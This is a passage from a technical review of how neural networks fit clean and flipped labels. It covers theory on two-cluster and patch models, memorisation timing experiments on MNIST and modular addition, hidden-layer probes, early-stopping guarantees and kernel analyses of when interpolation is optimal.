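at least η + C₄ if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃p,

where C₁ to C₄ are positive constants. Kou and colleagues found the same threshold for a single signal direction, so in the patch model a nonlinear rule needs at most a constant factor more data.

The patch model also requires a much weaker signal than the cluster model. For n = 100 and ignoring constants, ‖μ‖² has to exceed about √p/10 in the patch model, while Xu and colleagues require about 10√p. This is probably because the noise patch does not affect whether a neuron responds to the signal patch. A neuron that starts with a positive inner product with μ₁ responds to every signal patch μ₁ and to no patch −μ₁. Every example in the cluster therefore contributes to the neuron's updates from the first step, so its alignment does not depend on a chance surplus of examples.

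The cosine of the angle between the centres μ₁ and μ₂ must be below 1/2, so they need not be at right angles. Meng and colleagues prove that no example's loss weight is ever more than about twice another's. Less than half of the signal in an example from the wrong pair of clusters lies along the centre that the neuron is learning, so even with twice the weight it cannot outweigh an example from the right cluster.

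Their simulations fell outside these conditions, with a cosine of 0.8 and between 10 and 406 dimensions. In a plot of n against p/‖μ‖⁴, the boundary between high and low test accuracy was still a straight line, as the threshold predicts.

Meng and colleagues also suggest informally that when ‖μ‖ and the noise variance are constant, their network needs a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than p, whereas kernel methods need more than p² on a related problem. Their theorem does not support this, because it assumes that p is at least of order n², which rules out having more examples than dimensions.

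The patch result makes it plausible that fitting wrong labels remains harmless long after √n steps, but it does not prove this for the cluster model. It also does not cover test accuracy earlier in training, so it does not show whether the patch network goes through a stage at chance level.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves a different late-time guarantee. With inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, both the training error and the excess test error go to zero as n grows, at all sufficiently late times, even if the rule behind the labels is nonlinear. However, the result depends on a special initialisation in which some neurons are active only on tiny regions of the sphere, so they can fit individual labels with little effect elsewhere.

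### Removing the delay

If the delay comes from finding the centres among thousands of noise dimensions, a network that already has the right directions should generalise at once. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, tested this on XOR clusters with correct labels, using 400 examples in 80,000 dimensions. A normally trained network with 2,048 neurons overfitted by the fifth pass through the data but began to generalise only around the 80th.

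They then trained a network with just three neurons. It reached a test accuracy of about 75%, the most that three neurons can achieve on these data, and each neuron pointed along a different one of the four centres. They used the inner products of each input with these three neurons as the input to a larger network. They proved that, when the small network has learned such directions well enough, a single gradient step of the larger network fits all the training examples and gives a test error close to zero.

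In the experiment on XOR clusters, the three new coordinates contain far less noise than the original 80,000. The signal contributes up to 2 to each coordinate and the noise only about 0.035, up to a constant, so the change of input turns weak-signal data into strong-signal data. The theorem does not cover flipped labels, but the results for strong signals suggest that the larger network would not fit such labels at first, because the new inputs have lost most of the individual noise needed to memorise them.

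## In what order real networks fit clean and flipped labels

Under the cluster theorems, a network can fit flipped labels at the first step or only after the clean ones, depending mainly on n·SNR². In most experiments on images, networks fit clean labels first. None of the experiments below measured signal strength or noise dimension as the theorems define them, so every comparison with the cluster model is an interpretation.

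### Early experiments on images

Arpit and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, after giving 20% to 80% of the training images random labels. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. This is indirect evidence about the order of fitting, because the training accuracy combines clean and noisy examples.

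Liu and colleagues did separate clean from mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 experiment mentioned at the start. Their ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, predicted the true class of many mislabelled images before it fitted their wrong labels. On clean images, the difference between predicted probability and observed label shrank almost to zero after early learning, as the loss weight of clean examples does in the reduced model.

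### Memorisation times in a perceptron

In November 2026, Baygorrea and Gomes measured when a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons fits clean and flipped labels. They trained it on all 60,000 MNIST training images for 200 epochs (passes through the data), using the Adam optimiser and batches of 256. A flipped label was equally likely to be any of the nine wrong digits. They used noise rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, with ten random seeds for each. In another 29 runs, they tested other ways of corrupting labels and separated the effect of the noise from that of the starting weights.

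The table shows averages over the ten seeds. "Memorised" means the network predicts the wrong training label, and test accuracy is measured against the true labels.

| Noise rate | Noisy examples given their true label at epoch 5 | 10% memorised (epoch) | 50% memorised (epoch) | 90% memorised (epoch) | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.3%, epoch 5.6 | 85.5% |
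| 40% | 95.7% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 96.5%, epoch 4.9 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 94.8%, epoch 4.1 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 86.3%, epoch 3.1 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network predicted the wrong training label for at most 3% of the noisy examples. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, several epochs before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels.

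Baygorrea and Gomes later added 280 runs with other optimiser settings, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and flips that always turn a digit into the next one. None of the main runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy, but all those with plain stochastic gradient descent and momentum did, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. With next-digit flips, memorisation began slightly earlier, at epochs 7 to 10 when corrected for chance agreement. All these runs used the same architecture, and all the flips were synthetic.

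### Comparing the perceptron with the cluster model

With two classes, no method could recover the true labels from data in which 80% of them are flipped. With ten classes it is possible, because the true label only has to be more common than each wrong one. Suppose that there are K equally common classes with perpendicular centres of equal length, and that flips are spread evenly over the wrong classes. In the one-step calculation for a linear classifier, the step then fits a typical flipped label if p exceeds

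D · (n/K) · ‖μ‖², where D = (1 − η) − η/(K − 1).

D is the share of a class's examples with the true label minus the share with any particular wrong label, which is 1 − 2η for K = 2. For ten classes, D is 0.78 at η = 0.2 and still 0.11 at η = 0.8. With 6,000 images per digit, one step would fit a typical flipped label at η = 0.8 only if the squared length of an image's individual noise were about 670 times that of the signal. That seems implausible for handwritten digits, so the cluster model predicts the order that Baygorrea and Gomes observed.

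The same formula agrees with the runs in which every label was replaced. Labels drawn at random from all ten digits are right 10% of the time, so η is 0.9 and D is zero. Test accuracy was 10.1%, about what guessing would give. Labels drawn only from the nine wrong digits give η = 1 and D = −0.11, meaning the true label is the only one that never occurs in its class. The network learned not to predict it, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%.

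The reduced model of training predicts timing less well. In that model, more wrong labels lower the level at which the signal score settles, so the network should memorise them sooner, but in the experiment the halfway point moved later, from epoch 18 to epoch 23, as the noise rate rose. This is probably because the reduced model gives every example a separate noise direction. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, while there are 12,000 to 48,000 wrong labels, so the updates that fit different wrong labels must change the same weights and can interfere with each other. Varying the number of images at a fixed noise rate would test this.

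The final test errors, from 14.5% to 80%, are close to the noise rates, as they would be for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The overfitting here is therefore tempered, not benign. The earlier results on linear and leaky ReLU classifiers link harmful overfitting to having few dimensions per wrong label, p/(ηn), which is about 0.07 here at a noise rate of 20%. But those results assume more dimensions than examples, so they suggest an explanation for this network but don't prove it.

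### Larger networks and human errors

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for the same transition in convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They flipped half of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also used CIFAR-10N, whose wrong labels come from human annotators. At each epoch they computed every example's last-layer gradient and measured how many directions these gradients effectively spanned.

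The spread grew while the networks memorised wrong labels and shrank afterwards. Its peak rose from about 29 directions with clean labels to 97 with 60% of the labels flipped. In the experiments with synthetic flips, 69% to 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread were mislabelled. In those with human errors, 94% were. Correctly labelled images with a high loss typically contributed almost nothing, so the measure does not just pick out difficult images.

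The cluster model can explain the growth when the signal is strong, because the clean examples lose most of their loss weight early and the remaining gradients come mainly from noisy examples, each with its own noise. The later shrinking is harder to explain, since the noise directions in the model never change. It may depend on how the hidden layers transform their inputs during training. Measuring the dimension of the individual noise in the last hidden layer over time could test this.

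### Modular addition reverses the order

In May 2026, Liu and Lu trained networks that fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones. The task was to add two numbers modulo 113, and each input consisted of two one-hot vectors, one for each number. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and every gradient step used all of it. The order was the same with four optimisers, and the gap was larger at lower noise rates.

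To explain this, Liu and Lu compare how fast a small training step reduces the loss per example in each group. If L_c and L_n are the summed losses of the clean and noisy examples, these rates are

s_c = ⟨∇L_c, ∇L_c + ∇L_n⟩ / (number of clean examples)

s_n = ⟨∇L_n, ∇L_c + ∇L_n⟩ / (number of noisy examples).

At the start of training, the gradients of the two groups partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive. Liu and Lu argue that the noisy group makes more progress per example because it is smaller.

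Group size alone cannot be the reason. For the linear unit in the two-cluster model, s_c and s_n at the first step are proportional to the clean and noisy margins from the one-step calculation, so the noisy rate is always lower, however few noisy examples there are.

A more likely reason is that inputs overlap differently in modular addition. In the cluster model, examples of the same class share a signal, so learning the true label of one helps the network fit the true labels of the others. In modular addition, two different pairs that share a number in the same position always have different sums, so the inputs of pairs with the same sum do not overlap at all.

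A linear classifier shows what follows from this. After one step from zero weights, its score for a label on a training pair is, up to a common factor and constant,

- 2 if the label is the pair's own observed label,
- plus 1 for every other training pair that shares a number with it and has that observed label.

No pair that overlaps a clean pair has the same true sum, so only flipped labels can add support, and they contribute η on average. A noisy pair's wrong label is the correct sum of exactly two overlapping pairs, and on average one of them is in the training set. Including flipped labels, the noisy pair's average support is about 1.

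The observed label therefore scores 2 + η on a clean pair and 3 on a noisy pair, while a typical competing label scores about 1 on both. The observed label leads by about 1 + η on the clean pair and 2 on the noisy pair. The difference, 1 − η, is larger when fewer labels are wrong, which agrees with Liu and Lu's observation.

This calculation is for a linear classifier, not their ReLU networks. It predicts that the network should fit a noisy pair fastest when its wrong label is the correct sum of two overlapping pairs in the training set, and more slowly when neither of those pairs is in the training set. One could test this on their data.

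### The MNIST result is close to chance

Liu and Lu also report that a network fitted wrong labels first on MNIST. They trained a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 256 neurons, again using the whole training set at every step. After one epoch, accuracy was higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, and after two epochs the order had reversed.

However, a network can match a wrong label by accident, as Baygorrea and Gomes point out for their own measurements. If a network predicts the true digit equally often on images with clean and flipped labels, and the flips are uniform over the nine wrong digits, it matches a flipped label with probability (1 − clean accuracy)/9. The last column of the table gives this chance level.

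| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on clean labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Chance level for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

All four accuracies on the wrong labels are close to chance, so they show no sign of memorisation. The clean accuracy after the first epoch is unusual because, at about 2.9%, it is well below the 10% expected from guessing. This objection does not apply to modular addition, which has 113 possible answers and so a chance level below 1%.

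### Does batch size matter?

Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear when each step uses only a small batch of examples. Every step on the full training set pushes the network towards the same wrong labels, but a step that helps it memorise the wrong labels in one small batch generally does not help with those in the next.

Baygorrea and Gomes's results are compatible with this. After one epoch, the memorised share was at most 0.3 percentage points above chance for noise rates up to 80%. But they used small batches, so one epoch was 235 steps, compared with a single step in Liu and Lu's experiment. Measurements taken once per epoch could therefore miss an effect that lasts only a few steps.

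In the cluster model, batch size should hardly affect the order in which clean and flipped labels are fitted when steps are small, because one pass through the data in small batches adds up almost the same terms as one full-batch step. Training the modular-addition network with several batch sizes, and recording accuracy on clean and flipped labels after every step, would show whether the reversed order comes from the batches or from the task.

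### Recovering the rule from a network that fits 80% wrong labels

A network can learn the correct rule even if its predictions do not show it. Each hidden neuron in Liu and Lu's network has three lists of 113 weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. After training, each list roughly follows a wave. If a neuron's three waves have the same frequency and the phase of the answer wave is the sum of the other two phases, many such neurons together give the highest score to the correct sum. This solution is exact for neurons that square their input, and Liu and Lu found that ReLU networks come close to it.

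They used this structure to separate the rule from the memorised labels. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the answer weights and removed everything except that frequency from all three lists. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. A network built from the removed parts still fitted many of the wrong labels but generalised poorly.

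The method also partly worked on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Selecting whole neurons in the two-layer network helped much less than filtering frequencies, so the same neurons seem to store both the rule and the memorised labels.

We would expect this kind of coexistence from the cluster model. Keeping only the component of its weight vector along μ would give the best classifier, even if the memorised part dominated the predictions. Filtering also requires knowing in advance what the signal looks like, in this case a wave. A quantitative comparison would measure how much the kept and the removed frequencies each contribute to the output on new inputs. The ReLU makes this harder, because the outputs of the two filtered networks do not add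 up to the output of the original.

### Hidden layers that still separate the true classes

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found something similar in image classifiers without using a known rule. They trained seven combinations of network and dataset, from perceptrons on MNIST to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with up to 100% of the labels redrawn at random. At many points during training, they tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could predict the true class from the outputs of a hidden layer.

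One of their probes finds a single main direction for each class from the layer's outputs on all training images with that observed label. It then assigns a new image to the class whose direction is closest. The probe never uses the true labels. Another probe represents each class by several directions.

Early in training, probe accuracy mostly rose with the network's test accuracy. Once the network began to memorise, its test accuracy fell sharply, while the best probes usually lost less accuracy and levelled off higher. The hidden layers therefore still separated the true classes to some extent after the output had adapted to the wrong labels.

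Part of this separation does not come from learning. The probe with several directions per class was well above chance on untrained networks. In early layers of the ResNet-18, at high noise rates, it was more accurate before training than the network ever became. Measuring how much training adds requires comparing each probe with the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw images.

The one-direction probe resembles the one-step classifier Σ y_i x_i, applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. It gives all examples similar influence, so correct labels can outweigh scattered wrong ones. A classifier that has to fit every label gives the wrong ones more weight, which is why the classifier in the earlier example with p = 500 was much less accurate after very long training than after one step. The cluster model predicts that averaging works better than fitting every label when there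 are few dimensions per example.

Another comparison by Ketha and Ramaswamy supports this reading. They trained a logistic regression probe to fit the same corrupted labels. In most networks, the probe's accuracy on at least one layer fell with the network's after the early peak. At high noise rates, the one-direction probe almost always did better than the logistic probe late in training. They also suspect that fitting the corrupted labels harms the logistic probe. A direct test would measure, in each layer, the distance between the true class centres, the spread around them and the number of directions in that spread.

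The one-direction probe can also improve a network. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the weights of the output layer with the probe's class directions and set the biases to zero. Late in training, this usually raised test accuracy without any further training. It often lowered accuracy for the ResNet-18, especially at low noise rates, because that network's later layers did not contain better information about the true classes than its output. When they made the replacement at epoch 40 and then continued normal training on the corrupted labels, much of the gain often disappeared.

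## Whether stopping before interpolation helps

Benign overfitting concerns only the test error after a network has fitted every label, and the error may have been lower before that point. In the earlier two-cluster example with n = 100 and p = 500, the error rises from about 0.001% after one step to about 1.5% after very long training. Both figures are small, but stopping after one step would avoid more than 99.9% of the final errors.

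A network's test accuracy can also peak after interpolation. On weak-signal XOR clusters, it is still at chance when the network has fitted every training label. Whether to stop early therefore depends on how test accuracy changes throughout training.

### The best moment on two clusters

In the reduced model, no later classifier has a lower error on new inputs than the one after the first small step. A noisy example never has a larger margin than a clean one, so its loss weight is never smaller. Let ρ be the total influence of a noisy example on the weights so far, divided by that of a clean example. On new inputs, the signal part of the score is proportional to (1 − η) − ηρ, and the variance from memorised noise is proportional to (1 − η) + ηρ². A larger ρ therefore reduces the signal and increases the variance. Since ρ starts at 1 and never falls below it, the error is lowest after the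 first step.

The increase in error from further training depends on how far ρ rises. In the example with p = 500, ρ rises to 5. With p = 10,000, it rises only to 1.4, and the error goes from about 3.2% to 4.3%. In that case the first step already fits nearly all the flipped labels, so there is almost no chance to stop before interpolation.

### Guarantees for stopping early

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) gave an early guarantee for two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the neurons barely turn. The inputs have length 1 and lie in K tight clusters, each within a small distance ε₀ of its centre. When the labels are +1 and −1, up to a quarter of them in each cluster can be wrong. Gradient descent on the square loss then needs at most on the order of K steps, times a factor that depends on how distinct the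 centres are. At that point the network predicts the true label of every training example and of every new input within ε₀ of a centre.

The proof uses the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on each training example. Inputs from the same cluster have nearly the same gradient, so a few directions dominate this matrix. Gradient descent quickly fits the part of the labels along those directions and fits the rest slowly. The true labels lie along the dominant directions because whole clusters share them, while scattered wrong labels lie mostly along the others. Li and colleagues found a similar structure for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, where only 10 to 20 of the matrix's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

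They also proved that the weights must move far from their starting values to fit a wrong label. If two inputs are ε₀ apart and their labels differ by δ, the network's output has to change by δ over a distance of ε₀, which requires the weights to move by at least a constant times δ/ε₀. This minimum grows as the clusters get tighter, because ε₀ shrinks.

These theorems show that stopping early is safe, but not that training further does harm, because they give no test error for the network that fits every training label. Wen and colleagues compare stopping early with training to the end for the linear classifier whose final error does not vanish when p/n is fixed. Its error is at most of order n^−c, for some constant c > 0, at some point during the first pass through the data.

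Stopping early can also improve predicted probabilities even when it does not improve accuracy. With η = 0.1, the best possible score for the true label is 2.2, which gives an average logistic loss of 0.33 on new observed labels. Under long training, all scores grow without limit. A score of 10 gives the same predicted label but an average loss of 1.0, because the network gives the true label a probability close to 1 while a tenth of the observed labels are wrong.

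Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian, and the probability of each label follows a logistic function of the input, so wrong labels are most common near the boundary. With the best stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as n grows. Without stopping, the logistic loss on new data goes to infinity. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits every label needs exponentially many examples for good accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Networks may behave differently, though *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* shows that in one dimension, a rule that fits all noisy labels without varying wildly between data points has poor test loss.

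### Choosing when to stop

The best stopping time in these theorems depends on the unknown true rule, so in practice people choose it by accuracy on held-out data. The held-out labels can be noisy too, but if flips are independent of the input, the observed-label error is lowest exactly when the true-label error is lowest. The noise multiplies the difference in error between two stopping times by 1 − 2η, which is a fifth at η = 0.4, so detecting it takes a larger held-out set.

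*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that early stopping with noisy held-out labels works for uniform, symmetric flips, and that the same guarantee fails for other kinds of label noise. In the paper's experiments, noisy held-out labels still worked about as well as clean ones for every kind of noise tested.

### Learning and overfitting on separate time scales

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed feature learning to interpolation. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors without clusters. Each label is a number that depends on the input's component along one hidden direction, plus random noise of standard deviation τ. The network trains both layers on the square loss, and its output is the average over m neurons. The number of examples, n, grows in proportion to the number of weights,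 and the ratio n/(mp) is 0.3 in their main figures.

When the output weights start at a size independent of m, training has an early phase and a much later one:

- After a time of order 1, the neurons have turned towards the hidden direction. Training and test error have fallen together, in favourable cases to the lowest possible value.
- After a time of order m, the network starts to fit the random part of the labels. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises.

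Overfitting is delayed because the output weights grow slowly. By a bound due to Bartlett, a network can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if its average output weight is at least of order τ√(n/p), which is proportional to √m here. With n/(mp) = 0.3, that is about 17τ for 1,000 neurons and 35τ for 4,000, up to a constant. Overfitting begins only when the weights approach this size, so it starts later in larger networks, provided that the training set grows with them.

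In the late phase, the neurons' alignment with the hidden direction also falls to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The final test error is that of a kernel method, as if the network had never learned the direction. If the output weights start at order √m, the network largely skips the useful phase, because it can fit the noise without first turning its neurons.

The time scale of order m comes from a statistical physics method that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks. The rigorous results are weaker and show that the gap between training and test error stays small until a time of order m^(1/4).

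This setting has more weights but fewer dimensions than examples. Frei and colleagues left open whether fitting wrong labels can be harmless in that case. Here, fitting the labels does harm. This result may not carry over to flipped labels on clusters, because the labels here are numbers, the loss is different and the output weights can grow. On clusters, Han and colleagues also found that the second stage of training does harm, but only for test inputs that reuse training noise.

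### Deep networks that do best after fitting everything

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule. They trained image classifiers on 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars randomly labelled as cat or dog. They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and memorisation on the training cars. The models had roughly 1, 10 or 100 trained weights per example.

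Networks with fixed random features and small or shallow networks showed the usual overfitting, with test error rising as they fitted the random labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted all the cars, and early stopping did not visibly help. The same was true when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová switched to logistic loss with randomly cropped and mirrored images. It was also true for one residual network when they raised the share of random labels to 80%, although test error was then higher.

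The cars make the task easier in one respect, because a network could recognise them as cars and memorise their labels without changing how it classifies cats and dogs. A further experiment therefore assigned the random labels to cats and dogs instead. About half of these labels were correct by chance, so roughly 10% of all labels were wrong. The larger deep networks again did best after fitting all the training labels, but some of those trained with the square loss later became visibly worse.

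Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random. This is too broad, because validation accuracy rose and then fell dramatically when Wen and colleagues trained residual networks on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptrons also lost accuracy on MNIST, but had only two hidden layers.

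The number of weights per example may explain part of the difference. Wen and colleagues widened a 16-layer residual network while keeping 20% of the labels wrong. The best accuracy during training stayed about the same, but the final accuracy rose with width, so stopping early helped less. One of their networks, with about 2.7 million weights, has the same design as one that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used. It had roughly 50 weights per example in the ten-class task and 440 in the two-class task. Training it on 6,000 images from all ten classes would show whether this ratio or the number of classes matters more.

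Test error can also rise and then fall again. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. In the largest network, which had six hidden layers, test loss rose between about epoch 100 and epoch 7,000 while the network fitted the wrong labels, then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The networks with two and four hidden layers did not recover in this way, even after a million epochs. Stopping training at the first rise in test loss would miss such a recovery, although the loss may not fall below its earlier minimum.

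### A kernel with room for exceptions

To show that interpolation can be the best point of training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a kernel method. It predicts

f(x) = Σ_i c_i k(x_i, x),

where k is a fixed measure of similarity and training changes only the coefficients c_i. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the true label is the sign of the input's component along a fixed direction. A fraction 2η of the training labels is random, so a fraction η is wrong.

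The similarity k depends only on the cosine between two inputs. Different inputs are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, so for them only a constant and a linear term matter, and the constant turns out to have no effect on the errors. Let A be the strength of the linear term. An input has cosine 1 with itself, where the curved part of k adds a further amount, B. The training examples therefore have similarities

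A⟨x_i, x_j⟩/p for different examples, and A + B for an example with itself.

The linear part learns the rule. The remainder B acts like a separate memory for each training example. It helps fit that example's label but adds nothing to predictions on new inputs, which are not identical to any training example.

After the method has fitted every label, its predictions on new inputs are those of ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, with penalty b = B/A. The private stores absorb what the linear rule leaves unexplained. The best penalty is the unpredictable share of the labels' variance divided by the predictable share, which equals

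b* = π/(2(1 − 2η)²) − 1,

or about 1.45 for η = 0.1. This gives three regimes:

- If b is below b*, the linear part has to fit too much of the label noise itself. Test error falls, then rises, and early stopping helps.
- If b is above b*, test error falls until the end of training, but the final error is higher than with a better kernel.
- If b equals b*, the final error is lower than any error that a kernel in this family reaches at any earlier time.

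The boundary does not depend on n/p or on the size of the starting coefficients. The table applies their formulas to n = p, η = 0.1 and starting coefficients of zero.

| b | Test error at the start of training | Lowest test error | Test error after fitting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 30.9%, before the end | 35.4% |
| 1.45 | 31.9% | 30.9%, at the end | 30.9% |
| 5.4 | 31.9% | 31.2%, at the end | 31.2% |

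The critical kernel is strictly the best, but in this example an early-stopped kernel with b = 0.05 comes within 0.02 percentage points of it. The critical kernel is more practical because it doesn't require finding the right stopping time. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found on CIFAR-10 images too that kernels of some widths needed early stopping and others did not.

### What carries over to Gaussian clusters

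The boundary b* does not carry over to a network trained on two clusters. The theorem allows inputs to vary more in some directions than in others, but only within fixed limits and only if the rule is unrelated to those directions. With two clusters, the inputs vary most along μ, with variance 1 + ‖μ‖², and the rule depends on that same direction. The kernel model also uses the square loss, which pulls margins back once they exceed 1, while the logistic loss keeps increasing them. Its kernel is fixed, whereas a network's neurons can turn towards the cluster centres.

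The idea of a private store does carry over to the two-cluster model. Suppose each training example has an extra coordinate of squared length B that no other input shares. An example's own contribution to its margin then grows from p to p + B, while predictions on new inputs contain no additional noise. In the example with p = 500, setting B = 9,500 lowers the error after very long training from about 1.5% to about 0.001%, which is roughly the error after one step. The reduced model is only approximate here, but the direction of the effect is clear. In this model, a larger store brings the final classifier closer to the first-step classifier but never makes it better than the first-step classifier.

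Deep networks might build such a store in their hidden layers. Kubo and colleagues compared average hidden activations for clean and mislabelled images of the same class. As their networks fitted the wrong labels, the two averages moved apart, most strongly in the later layers. In the two deeper networks, test images that the network classified correctly stayed close to the clean group. The network with four hidden layers separated the groups about as well as the one with six, but its test loss did not recover, so separation alone is not enough for recovery. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how trained networks come to tolerate random labels.

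### Flipping labels afresh at every step

Another way to limit memorisation is to add label noise on purpose. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the patch model with correct training labels and a weak signal, with n·SNR² below 1 up to logarithmic factors. At every step, the method flips each label with a small probability q, independently of earlier steps. The activation is the squared ReLU, so the signal and noise coefficients both grow exponentially from small starting values.

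Under ordinary gradient descent, the noise coefficients grow faster than the signal coefficients and fit the labels. The loss weights then shrink before the network has learned the signal, and the test error is at least 24%. With fresh label flips, the theorem bounds the test error by 2 exp(−Cp/n²) for some constant C, while the training loss stays well above zero.

The flips limit memorisation because they push hardest against well-fitted examples. An example's loss weight g becomes 1 − g when its label flips, so the average push towards its usual label is

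(1 − q)g − q(1 − g) = g − q,

which is zero at a margin of ln((1 − q)/q), or 2.2 for q = 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that memorisation then fluctuates around a constant level while the signal keeps growing until it dominates predictions on new inputs.

The step size may matter more than the theorem implies. The average push on the signal is also g − q, averaged over the examples, so it should nearly vanish once memorisation has settled. By this rough calculation, the signal's remaining growth comes from random fluctuations, which are weaker for smaller steps. The theorem sets no lower limit on the step size, so simulations with several step sizes would be a useful check. In the published simulation, with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% flips, test accuracy improved steadily, but n·SNR² was 1.6, which is close to the threshold rather than far below it.

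A fixed wrong label pushes in the same direction at every step, so the network can memorise it, whereas fresh flips largely cancel over time. By the same calculation, adding fresh flips to an example with a fixed wrong label would hold its margin near 2.2 in favour of the wrong label, so the network would still fit that label, but less confidently.
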